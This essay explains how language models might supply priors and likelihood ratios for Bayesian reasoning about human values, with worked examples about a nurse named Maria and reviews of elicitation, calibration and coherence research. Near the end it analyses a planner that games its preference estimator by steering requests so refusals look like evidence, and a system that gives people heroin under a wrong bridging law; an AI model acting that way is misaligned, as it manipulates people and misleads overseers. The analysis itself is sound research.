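# Using Language Models to Estimate Priors and Likelihood Ratios for Bayesian Reasoning about Human Preferences

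## Bayes' rule applied to statements about what people value

Bayesian reasoning about human preferences means assigning probabilities to claims about what people value and using Bayes' rule to revise them as evidence comes in. A plain-language claim about what a person or group values, such as "Maria values family time more than extra pay", is called a value statement. Revising its probability requires a prior, which is the probability of the statement before considering the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true. For most questions about values, nobody has measured either. A large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, will give a figure for both when asked, and some proposals for making AI systems serve human wishes depend on such figures. Judging whether to trust them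 takes a little probability theory.

### The rule in odds form

Odds make the rule easiest to see. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.60 is the same as odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule is then

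posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior is the probability of the statement once the evidence has had its effect. The more familiar version of the theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Anyone who writes that out for the statement, writes it out again for its negation, and divides one by the other will find that the overall probability of the evidence cancels. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point to this as the attraction of odds: nobody has to work out how common the evidence is in general.

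Suppose the prior for the statement about Maria is 0.60, and she turns down paid overtime. Suppose also that she would do this with probability 0.75 if the statement is true and 0.25 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the prior odds of 1.5 become posterior odds of 4.5, and the posterior probability is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
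|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

With the low prior and the weak ratio, the refusal raises the statement's probability from 0.30 to 0.39, so the statement is still more likely false than true. Orloff and Bloom give a more extreme example, with figures meant only as an illustration. Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, affects one person in 15,000, and certain eye problems are ten times as common among people who have it. A patient with those eye problems still has less than one chance in a thousand of having the disease, because a likelihood ratio of ten is too small to offset such a low prior.

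Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would have changed the belief about Maria exactly as much as 0.75 and 0.25 did. The denominator is usually harder to estimate, because the statement can be false in several ways. Maria might value the pay more, or she might weigh the two equally. If those cases are equally probable, and she would refuse overtime with probability 0.10 in the first and 0.40 in the second, the average is the 0.25 used above. Someone who considers only the first case will use 0.10, get a ratio of 7.5, and end up with a probability of 0.92 that the statement is true.

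Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In natural logarithms, Maria's case is 0.41 + 1.10 = 1.50 (after rounding). Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives the main reason for preferring this scale: a given piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting point. Maria's refusal adds 1.10 whether a person began at a probability of 0.60 or 0.05. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are minus and plus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move a belief away from them.

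Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided the pieces of evidence meet the condition Orloff and Bloom call conditional independence. This means that if the statement is true, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of the other, and the same holds if the statement is false. If Maria also moved to a job with a shorter commute, and that evidence met the condition and had a ratio of 2, the odds would double to 9 and the probability would rise to 0.90. When the condition fails, multiplying the ratios can count the same information twice.

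The mathematics is not in dispute, but the inputs are hard to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that likelihoods are typically easier to determine than direct probabilities, and less subjective. One of its examples is a medical test, where a laboratory can count how often patients who have the disease test positive. Nobody has made a comparable count of how often people known to value family time more than pay refuse overtime.

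### Three things the statement could be about

A probability of 0.60 "that people value family time more than extra pay" could mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

It could be about one person, as with Maria. The statement is then true or false of her, and 0.60 expresses uncertainty about which.

A statement about what people value could be about a group, such as the staff of Maria's hospital. The unknown is then the share of staff who hold the value. This is easy to confuse with the probability that Maria holds it, because the share is a sensible prior for an individual. If 60% of the staff hold the value and nothing else is known about Maria, her probability is 0.60. But a single figure doesn't show how certain the estimate of the share is. Suppose one analyst is certain that the share is 60%, and another thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely. Both give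 Maria a probability of 0.60. If a randomly chosen colleague holds the value, the first analyst has no reason to change anything, while the second should shift weight toward 90% and raise Maria's probability to 0.75. If a language model returns only "60%", we can't tell which analyst it resembles. In discussing earlier work, *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) draws a related distinction between checking a stated probability against the relative frequency of an answer and checking it against whether an event holds.

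The statement could also be about what Maria would endorse after thinking about her mortgage, her children's ages and how she felt about the last few years. She may turn down overtime every week and then decide, after looking calmly at her finances, that this was a mistake. Refusing overtime on a Friday afternoon is fairly good evidence of her present inclination but weaker evidence of her considered view, so the likelihood ratio should be smaller when the statement is about her considered view. If the prompt doesn't specify which one is meant, the model's interpretation may change from one call to the next.

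### Getting a probability out of a model

Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration* that "an LLM has no single probability for an answer." Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, likewise list several quantities called probability: the chance of the next token (a word or a piece of one), the likelihood of an exact string of text, and a percentage that the model writes out. Elicitation means obtaining a probability from a person or a model, and there are three main ways to do it with a model.

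Token probabilities are the probabilities a language model assigns, at every step, to each token that could come next. For a yes-or-no question, Li and colleagues add up the probabilities of the various forms of "yes" and of "no", then rescale the two totals to sum to one. For longer answers, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes two conventional methods. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The other shows the model its own answer and reads off the probability that the model will judge it "True".

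The same method can yield a likelihood ratio directly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about favourite authors. The prior odds come from comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is". The likelihood ratio comes from comparing the probabilities it assigns to a remark about preferring to read social observers, once after each author's name. Any exact sentence has a tiny probability because there are endless other ways to put the same thought, but the remark is identical on both sides of the ratio, so much of this effect cancels. Imran and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether token probabilities accurately represent the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

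Token scores call for caution because they can depend on the prompt as well as the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, kept the answers fixed, and changed only the text placed before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also notes that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the first token does not measure the probability of the answer it eventually reaches.

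The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do this for every quantity in Bayes' rule: the prior, the probability of the evidence, the posterior, and the likelihood of the evidence if the outcome holds and if it does not. Their tasks include judging whether an action is moral and whether people in a given country would accept it. They ask for a percentage, and also try asking the model to imagine answering the question ten times and state how many times it would call the claim true. They treat the replies as behavioral commitments and do not assume that the numbers match anything inside the model, which seems right.

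The probabilities that models state are coarse. Jhang cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five. This may be tolerable for a prior but not for a small likelihood, where one five-point step can change the likelihood ratio greatly. If the numerator is 0.30, lowering the denominator from 0.10 to 0.05 doubles the ratio from 3 to 6. If a model states a prior of 100%, Bayes' rule will leave it at 100% whatever the evidence.

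Researchers have tried to make the probabilities that language models state less coarse or less extreme. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the alternative digits using their probabilities, which turns a written "95" into a continuous estimate. Jhang instead asks for five candidate probabilities with weights and takes the weighted mean. Compared with a single direct estimate, this reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 6.5 to 39 percentage points across all 15 model configurations he tested. The drawback is that in most configurations the answers also moved less in response to new information, by up to 13.7 points.

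Repeated sampling requires neither access to the model's internals nor a figure stated by the model. A researcher can ask the model a hundred times, with some randomness in its output, whether Maria values family time more than extra pay, and record 0.60 if it answers yes 60 times. This figure carries sampling error (about five percentage points either way with a hundred samples, about eleven with twenty), and every sample costs money. A model whose text supports "probably yes" may also answer yes every time, in which case the recorded frequency of 1.00 reflects the consistency of its answers rather than the strength of the case. Atwell and colleagues also combine sampling with stated figures by asking for a percentage several times with the randomness turned on.

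### Calibration, coherence and the Brier score

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true, so about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. They are coherent when they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the world. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where a true claim is coded 1 and a false one 0. A lower score is better.

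Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.90 to each of ten value statements and 0.10 to each negation, and five of the statements are true. Each pair sums to one, so the probabilities are coherent within these pairs. They are still badly calibrated, because only half of the statements given 0.90 are true. The Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 0.50 to everything.

Answering 0.50 for every statement happens to be calibrated here, but it doesn't separate the true statements from the false ones. A more useful system might give 0.80 to five statements, of which four are true, and 0.20 to the other five, of which one is true. This system is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.16. The Brier score is worth reporting alongside calibration because it distinguishes the two systems.

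A model's probabilities can also be well calibrated but incoherent. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support but, when the question contains a "not", gives a probability of 0.6 that the same claim lacks support. The two should sum to 1. The 0.7 could be well calibrated over many cases, and a test that used only the positive wording would miss the problem. Bayes' rule provides another coherence check. Suppose a model gives a prior of 0.60 for Maria and likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25, but gives 0.70 when asked directly for the posterior. These numbers are inconsistent, because the prior and likelihoods imply a posterior of 0.82. The check does not show which of the four numbers is wrong. Replacing the stated posterior with one computed by the rule makes it coherent with the prior and likelihoods, but any errors in them carry over to the result.

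Checking calibration requires a record of what was true. Chen and Li invent small worlds in which every count and likelihood is known, so they can calculate the correct posterior exactly. In one of these worlds, the correct answer was 0.694, but a commercial decision service returned 0.84 through one of its question formats and 0.97 through another. No such record exists for people's values, so researchers have to rely on survey answers, choices, or the interpretations of experts who know the person or the culture. Each of these standards is imperfect, and the meaning of "calibrated" depends on which one is used.

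A model's probabilities are calibrated against a survey if, among people it gives a 0.70 probability of agreeing with a statement, about 70% say they agree. People shade their answers to look good, and the wording of the question also affects what they say. When the model estimates the share of a group that agrees, the natural measure of error is the difference between its estimate and the share found in the survey.

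Choices are less direct evidence of what a person values than they seem, because they record only what the person did. Maria may have refused the overtime because of a bad back. Choices can test a prediction, such as the probability that she refuses the next shift too. If the two refusals are conditionally independent, the numbers above put this at 0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25, or about 0.66. But a posterior of 0.50 with likelihoods of 0.92 and 0.40 also gives 0.66, so a model could predict which shifts she refuses well for years and still be wrong about what she values.

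Expert readings address the statement itself and may be the closest available measure of a person's considered view, which a quick survey or a single choice doesn't capture. But calibration against experts measures only agreement with them, including any shared mistakes. The different substitutes for a person's true values can also conflict in a single case. Suppose Maria ticks "pay matters more" on a questionnaire, while an interviewer who spent an afternoon with her concludes the opposite. The posterior of 0.82 then has a squared error of 0.67 against the questionnaire and 0.03 against the interviewer.

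## Proposals to separate priors from likelihoods, and the arguments for and against them

An early proposal for building AI systems around plain-language priors had people supply the numbers. Paul Christiano made it in *Learning the prior* (2020) because he was worried about how neural networks generalise. A network can fit past data in many ways, and which one it learns depends on details of its training, such as a preference for small weights. Christiano treats these details as an implicit prior, and a strange one, because nothing ties it to what a sensible person would believe after studying the same data. The network may therefore go wrong on new cases that differ from the old ones.

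If there were little data, a person could read it all and make the forecasts. If there were too many forecasts for one person, they could make a random sample of them, and a network could learn to imitate those. Networks are fairly reliable at this on average, because the cases they fill in come from the same pool as the cases they learned from. However, commenters on the essay pointed out that a failure too rare to appear in the sample would go unnoticed, and Christiano agreed. The problem becomes hard when the past data run to billions of examples, which nobody can read.

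For this case Christiano introduces a few pages of background material, Z, which might contain rules for extrapolating trends, general assumptions about the world and guesses for various quantities. A person judges how plausible Z is on its face. The person also judges, for one past case x at a time, how probable the outcome y was if Z is true. A search then looks for the Z with the highest score:

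log prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all past cases

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, while in the new ones some stand on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a picture with a white lower half shows a husky" fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, so the prior decides between them. The procedure runs as follows, with z as the set of written instructions:

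1. People judge how plausible various versions of z are, and a network learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how probable a label is for a given photograph if z is correct, and a network learns to predict those judgements too.
3. A search uses both networks to find the z with the highest score.
4. As the search moves to new versions of z, people judge some of these as well, and the networks retrain on the new judgements.
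5. People use the winning z to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask people for the probability of z directly. Instead, people compare two versions of z and pick the more plausible one, and the networks turn many such comparisons into scores.

The same score works for value statements. Suppose Maria's manager has asked her to work overtime four times, always on an even-numbered date, and she has refused every time. One explanation is that she values family time more than extra pay. This has a prior of 0.60 and gives each refusal a probability of 0.75. Another is that she refuses all requests made on even-numbered dates. This gives each refusal a probability of 1, but a sensible person might give it a prior of one in a thousand. In natural logarithms, the first explanation scores −0.51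 − 1.15 = −1.66 and the second scores −6.91, so the first scores higher. The second would score higher only after 23 such refusals.

A search for the single best z discards every other candidate, which matters if the best has a probability of 0.82 and its rival 0.18. Christiano wants Z to express uncertainty, for instance by stating that a quantity lies between 2 and 3. The first term of the score then becomes a penalty for how far Z departs from the prior distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Barnes notes that the result then matches a correct Bayesian update on all the data. This holds exactly only if the second term averages the log likelihoods over the possibilities that Z leaves open. With one refusal and the original figures for Maria, the best-scoring distribution gives the statement a probability of 0.82, as the odds form did.

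The search may be very hard. Barnes points out that text has no gradient, meaning that no calculation shows which small change of wording would raise the score. A long z would also take people an impractical amount of time to read, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words efficiently. Christiano was also more doubtful in later comments, writing that Z would probably have to look a lot like a neural network's weights to compete with the network. This matters less for value statements, since people already put their values into words, although Maria may never put some of what she cares about into words.

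*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* already uses a simpler search over text. A language model looks at examples, responses and their scores, then proposes better instructions for another model. It repeats this process, keeping the instructions that perform best. Any strategy it finds should appear in the instructions, where a person can read it. But the search selects on performance and has no prior term, so its scoring would not penalize the rule about even-numbered dates.

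### Asking for the posterior directly

A reader of Barnes's post asked why the scheme needs a separate prior and likelihood. If z amounts to what a person believes after seeing the data, the reader suggested, the scheme could just ask for the posterior. Barnes replied that the scheme is meant for cases where the person can't take in all the data and so has no posterior to report. The person can still supply a prior and judge one case at a time, and the machine does the long calculation in between.

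This answer works less well for Maria than for a billion photographs. A language model can read all the hospital's information about her overtime at once, and asking for the posterior directly takes one question, while estimating the prior and likelihoods separately takes several. Asking directly may also work better in some cases. A model that sees all the refusals together can take into account that three of them fell in the week she hurt her back, while the score above adds up the log likelihoods as though each refusal were independent evidence.

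The better argument for splitting the question is that it makes errors easier to find. A manager may think 0.25 is too low a probability of refusal for a nurse who doesn't put family time first. She can change it to 0.50 and see the posterior fall from 0.82 to 0.69. If the model had given only 0.82, she would have nothing specific to dispute. Experiments are needed to show whether splitting the question also makes the answer more accurate.

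### Replacing the human judge with a language model

In Barnes's scheme, the networks that score z learn from people's answers to the same questions, and people keep supplying new answers as the search continues. Someone who asks an off-the-shelf language model for a prior skips both the training and the new answers. Christiano wanted to avoid relying on a neural network's unexamined prior, and the model's 0.60 comes from a neural network, so this partly defeats his purpose. People can at least compare that number with their own.

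One critic of the scheme objected that humans are very bad at assigning priors, even to fairly simple statements. A defender replied that a person with enough help could always adopt the network's prior if it seemed better. Christiano suggests treating the human as an oracle for a reasonable prior while researchers study the search, and dropping that assumption later. If a language model replaces the human, the main question is whether its prior is reasonable.

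Language models seem most likely to go wrong when estimating very small priors. A model that gives only multiples of 0.05 would have to assign the date rule either zero or at least 0.05, where a person would assign 0.001. With a prior of 0.05, the rule becomes more probable than the ordinary explanation after nine refusals instead of 23, and with a prior of zero it never could. Comparing pairs of statements may avoid some of this problem, because a model can rank the date rule far below the alternative without stating a tiny probability.

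Long lists of claims are difficult for any judge to score because the score requires a joint prior for all of them. Multiplying the separate priors assumes that the claims are independent. Twenty independent claims with a probability of 0.90 each would have a joint probability of only 0.12, but one person's values tend to go together, so the true figure could be much higher. Asking about the claims in pairs doesn't determine the joint probability either. Suppose two hospitals each have four equally common kinds of nurse, and consider three value statements: family time over pay (F), a short commute over seniority (C), and steady hours over variety (S).

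| Kind of nurse | Values held in hospital 1 | Values held in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F and C | F, C and S |
| 2 | F and S | F only |
| 3 | C and S | C only |
| 4 | None | S only |

In both hospitals, half the nurses hold each of the three values, and a quarter hold both values in any pair. But no nurse in the first hospital holds all three, while a quarter of those in the second do. Questions about one or two statements at a time would therefore have the same correct answers for both hospitals.

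### Ideological inference engines

Joint probabilities matter a great deal for ideological inference engines, a proposed design that represents human values as a growing set of propositions. People write the initial set, which could be a charter of moral axioms (not necessarily consistent), one side of a debate, or a record of somebody's thoughts. A language model then proposes similar propositions. In a stricter variant, a filter admits a new proposition only if the existing set supports it. The filter uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Finally, an "entailment verifier" ranks an AI system's possible actions by how well they fit the set.

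The design assigns no prior to a proposition and computes no posterior. The filter's support score is the closest thing to a probability, but it measures whether a sentence follows from other sentences, and a sentence can follow from the set without being true of anyone. Once the filter admits a proposition, the design uses it as a premise for later ones and keeps no record of its uncertainty. Suppose the seed is certain, and each new proposition has a 0.90 probability of being true if the one before it is true, and is false otherwise. The tenth proposition after the seed then has a probability of about 0.35, but the design treats it the same as the seed. The set can become much more detailed, even though the design adds no evidence about people after the seed beyond what the language model already contains.

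Likelihoods appear in the entailment verifier. In one version, a model estimates how likely a behaviour is to follow from the propositions, or the propositions from the behaviour. These figures are hard to interpret, because some behaviour is likely whatever people value. A suggested fix is to compare the figure for each proposition with the figure for its negation. When the figures estimate how likely the behaviour is given the proposition or its negation, their ratio is the likelihood ratio. The design uses it to rank what an AI system might do, but never to revise a proposition. A small change would make the engine Bayesian. Each proposition could carry its own odds, which would change whenever somebody's behaviour provided evidence.

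The design also assumes that a small seed plus enough computing power can approximate human values as closely as anyone likes. If the seed contains too little information, its author compares the problem to enlarging a blurred photograph, since many different sharp pictures would shrink to the same blur. The language model's knowledge of people may then help select better candidates, but it can't guarantee the right one.

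### The claim that models already hold a usable prior

Some writers put much more weight on the knowledge in language models. They imagine an AI system that accepts that it should act on human values and that it doesn't fully know what they are. It could take its initial priors from language models, which contain a huge amount of detailed information about what people value. They argue that Bayesian learning will converge on the truth as long as these priors are not completely wrong. Training a language model also approximates Bayesian learning fairly well, so further training could do the updating.

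In the textbook case, evidence overwhelms a poor prior. Four conditionally independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise a probability from 0.05 to 0.81. This requires the truth to be among the hypotheses with a prior above zero, the evidence to favour it over the alternatives, and the likelihoods to be correct. A model trained on a wide range of text is more likely to have the truth among its hypotheses, but it's much less clear that this training makes its likelihoods correct. A model could also be extremely good at predicting what people say and do without anything in it marking which of those predictions are about their values.

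A related proposal was to make AI systems more ethical by putting ethics into a Bayesian prior, built from examples of good and bad behaviour and from human feedback. A critic objected that this adds technical difficulty for no benefit. Developers already use such examples and feedback to train models directly. A prior also has to assign probabilities to hypotheses, which a collection of example situations doesn't do.

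The same critic thought learning a prior was worthwhile where no clear signal shows which way to update. People are not always good at saying what they want, so a system that learns from their approval may get better at winning approval without giving them what they want. A useful prior would have to represent how feedback goes wrong, but the proposal did not mention these errors.

I find the objection strong against a prior stored in a network's weights. It is weaker against explicit value statements, because each statement is already a hypothesis and getting its probability from a model takes little compute. But the point about feedback applies to both. Maria's words and actions can mislead in many ways, and a prior over her values doesn't describe those ways, however detailed it is.

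### The identification problem

*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, an online forum post, makes a more general version of this argument. It claims that a prior over preferences is of little use because almost the entire problem lies in how to update it. Inferring preferences from behaviour requires assuming some link between the two, which the post calls a bridging law. Its example comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to help a person achieve a goal that only the person knows. A common bridging law there is that people know what they want and act on it, apart from random mistakes. A system using this law could give somebody heroin, see them ask for more, and conclude that heroin satisfies their preferences.

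A less dramatic case shows how much the bridging law matters. Suppose Maria either acts on her values or says no out of habit whenever her manager asks at short notice. Her probability of refusing a short-notice request is then:

| What Maria values | If she acts on her values | If she says no out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Family time more than extra pay | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Extra pay more than family time | 0.10 | 0.90 |

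A system that assumes Maria acts on her values will use a likelihood ratio of 9. After five refusals, a prior of 0.60 becomes 0.99999 and a prior of 0.01 becomes 0.998. If Maria really wants the money and says no out of habit, the system becomes almost certain of something false with either prior. According to the post, a wrong bridging law will end badly "for almost any prior", and in this example only a prior of zero would prevent the error.

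Now suppose the system gives the habit a probability of 0.50, whatever Maria values. One refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and raises the probability that she puts family first from 0.60 to 0.73. Further refusals can never raise it above 0.75. Three of the four combinations in the table predict refusals equally well, so no number of refusals can change their probabilities relative to one another. (Multiplying the odds by 1.8 for every refusal would give 0.90 after three. This is a mistake, because the same habit may lie behind all of them.)

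The 0.75 therefore depends on the probabilities initially given to the combinations. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that an AI system needs a joint prior over what people value and how their values lead to behaviour. The fact that people are biased and know their own preferences imperfectly is too vague to produce a likelihood. The post also refers to an earlier "Occam's razor" result that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate values from biases.

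Likelihoods from a language model might seem to avoid the problem. Instead of applying one formula to everyone, a model can take into account that Maria has just finished a double shift, or that her manager asked in front of her colleagues. Its training data also includes many descriptions of people acting against their own wishes. People infer each other's values every day with some success, so they presumably share workable assumptions about how values lead to actions, and a model may learn these assumptions from their writing.

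I think this makes a reasonable bridging law more likely, but one is still needed. If a model gives a probability of 0.25 that a nurse who prefers the pay will refuse, it is in effect averaging over habits, moods and back pain, with weights from a joint prior that nobody has seen. If the model gives too little weight to habit, more refusals from Maria won't expose the error, because her habit and her love of her family predict the same refusals. Experiments on people's choices can give some idea of how rational a model assumes people to be, but that is only one part of the link.

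Asking the model about each combination separately would at least make the assumptions visible. In Maria's case, this takes four likelihoods and a probability for the habit, and somebody has to think of the habit beforehand. Asking separately also shows which evidence would help. Suppose the habit affects only short-notice requests, and Maria accepts a shift offered two weeks ahead. If her probability of accepting was 0.10 if she puts family first and 0.90 if she puts pay first, the probability that she puts family first falls from 0.75 to 0.25. But this result depends on the further assumption that the habit affects only short-notice requests.

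People also disagreed in the comments on the post about whether a system with a wrong bridging law would manipulate the evidence. One commenter described a system in which an estimator updates its beliefs about preferences by a fixed rule, and an actor chooses whatever actions will make the estimator report the best result. The actor then has a reason to push the estimator toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. The commenter argued that a single Bayesian agent has no such reason, because it can't expect its own beliefs to move in a chosen direction. In the original example, Maria refuses with probability 0.55, which raises the probability of the statement to 0.82, and accepts with probability 0.45, which lowers it to 0.33. The weighted average is 0.60, the same as the prior. Such an agent could still learn something false from a wrong bridging law and act on it. The original poster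 replied that the system would not regard giving people heroin as manipulation, because under its bridging law this is a perfectly good way to satisfy them.

This dispute matters for language models because a planning program that gets its likelihoods from a fixed language model has the two-part structure. If giving Maria time off is cheaper than paying her more, the planner does well by making all its requests at short notice, which she keeps refusing. The model's likelihoods don't account for her habit of refusing short-notice requests, so her refusals are treated as evidence that she wants time off, and the planner gets credit for giving it to her.

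### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, argue that language models don't need to follow Bayes' rule if the program that directs them does. This program, the controller, decides which model or tool to use, when to ask a person, and when to stop. It keeps probabilities for the few unknowns that matter to its decisions and treats each message from a model as an observation. For a possible state of the world y, the update is:

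new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × P(message | y)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the controller rescales the results so that they sum to one. The exponent α is a reliability weight for the source of the message, and a value below 1 reduces the evidence's effect on the result.

The argument for this design rests partly on weaknesses of language models. A model can assign high probability to its next word while the relevant question is still unresolved, or spread probability over many wordings of a clear answer. Papamarkou and colleagues also cite tests in which models' predictions broke rules that Bayesian predictions should obey, and they consider the resources needed to make the models themselves Bayesian prohibitive. Explicit probabilities take little storage and can replace a long record of past exchanges. The controller can also use them to calculate whether another question is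 worth asking, by comparing the expected improvement in its decision with the burden of asking.

The controller can learn its likelihoods from past messages and outcomes instead of using a language model's own estimates. Suppose a language model expresses a certain level of confidence that Maria puts family first. Of past statements with that level of confidence, 80% turned out to be true, compared with 60% of statements overall. The likelihood ratio is the odds of 4 (80% to 20%) divided by the base odds of 1.5 (60% to 40%), or about 2.7. If the controller multiplied its prior odds of 1.5 by 4, it would count the base rate twice and get a probability of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.80.

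Learning likelihoods in this way requires a record of outcomes. Papamarkou and colleagues' examples are whether code passes its tests, what caused a computer system to fail, and which agent or tool is likely to succeed at a task, all of which have outcomes that somebody can eventually check. Their paper allows human ratings to replace such outcomes. It also suggests treating a user's priorities, such as how much she minds a loss of privacy, as unknowns that the controller revises from her feedback. But feedback is a form of behaviour, so the controller needs a bridging law to interpret it.

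Papamarkou and colleagues consider the objection that the controller is unnecessary because careful prompting already works. They agree that prompting can work well when tasks are short and mistakes are easy to correct, but argue that explicit probabilities become more useful as tasks get longer and the stakes rise. The paper presents designs and no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be. They also consider the worry that the controller only shifts the difficulty to estimating the likelihoods. They propose learning the likelihoods from labelled outcomes, recalibrating them as new data arrive, and weakening the updates when the likelihoods may be wrong or the sources may share errors. These remedies seem sensible for software, where labels are plentiful, but for human values they depend on the quality of the substitute labels.

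A controller can keep Maria's posterior consistent with its inputs, but theory cannot show that a language model's prior of 0.60 is close to the share of similar nurses who put family first, or that its likelihoods match how often those nurses refuse overtime. A survey could test the prior, and matching the survey to overtime records could test the likelihoods. Only experiments can show whether the computed posterior is more accurate than one the model gives directly. Overtime records alone would not be enough, since refusals out of habit look the same as refusals for family. An interview might distinguish them, if Maria knows why she refuses and is willing to say.

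## Tests of whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

A researcher can check whether a model's numbers about Maria are consistent by comparing the posterior the model states with the one its prior and likelihoods imply. This check doesn't require a survey, overtime records or any other record of the truth, so it works for moral questions as well as medical tests. Most experiments so far have used subjects other than values, such as favourite authors, hospital jobs and animals, so their results bear only indirectly on value statements.

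### The direction and the size of an update

Evidence should change the log odds between two rival answers by exactly the log likelihood ratio. Imran and colleagues built their test on this. For a pair of answers, such as Shakespeare and Austen as somebody's favourite author, they calculated two quantities:

expected change = log [P(evidence | answer 1) / P(evidence | answer 2)]

observed change = log [P(answer 1 | evidence) / P(answer 2 | evidence)] − log [P(answer 1) / P(answer 2)]

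The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected changes over many such comparisons. It is 1 when the observed changes increase linearly with the expected ones, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

GPT-4o wrote the test material, which covers ten categories. Each category has at least five possible answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, which gives 6,460 comparisons in total. Imran and colleagues took all the probabilities from the model's token probabilities and used a separate run for each quantity, so the model could not copy a figure from one run to another. They tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The table includes a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families.

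| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

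Larger models did better, and across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The coefficient also rose with scores on four of six general benchmarks, but its relation to the length of training was not statistically significant. Even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons. Some of these errors probably mean little, because GPT-4o was told to include evidence that favours no answer, and when the expected change is close to zero, its sign can be due to chance.

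The slope column is more worrying than the correlation column. A line fitted through the observed and expected changes would have a slope of 1 for a perfect Bayesian, and no model in the table reached 0.5. The correlation coefficient doesn't reflect this, because multiplying every observed change by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A model whose changes were always 40% of the expected size would still have a coefficient of 1. If the largest Qwen model's slope of 0.48 applied to Maria, her refusal would add 0.53 to the log odds instead of 1.10, and the probability that she puts family first would rise from 0.60 to 0.72 instead of 0.82.

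Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models updated too little. They found that the slope was lower for less probable evidence, which suggests that the likelihoods may be the problem. In a long sentence, small differences in log likelihood at each word add up, and many of them reflect style, so the "expected" change may be larger than the sentence's content justifies.

Imran and colleagues also measured the error directly, as the mean squared difference between the expected and observed changes. They pointed out that a model that spreads its probability evenly over all tokens would get a perfect score of zero, because both changes would always be zero. They suspect that an error measure of this kind explains why earlier work by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

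Atwell and colleagues measured error using the percentages in chat models' answers. They asked for five probabilities per item and calculated the implied posterior from three, the prior and the two likelihoods. The root-mean-square gap between the stated and implied posteriors was 0.197 for GPT-4o mini, 0.269 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.454 for Mistral 7B. With a gap of 0.20, the stated posterior for Maria could be 0.62 when the prior and likelihoods implied 0.82.

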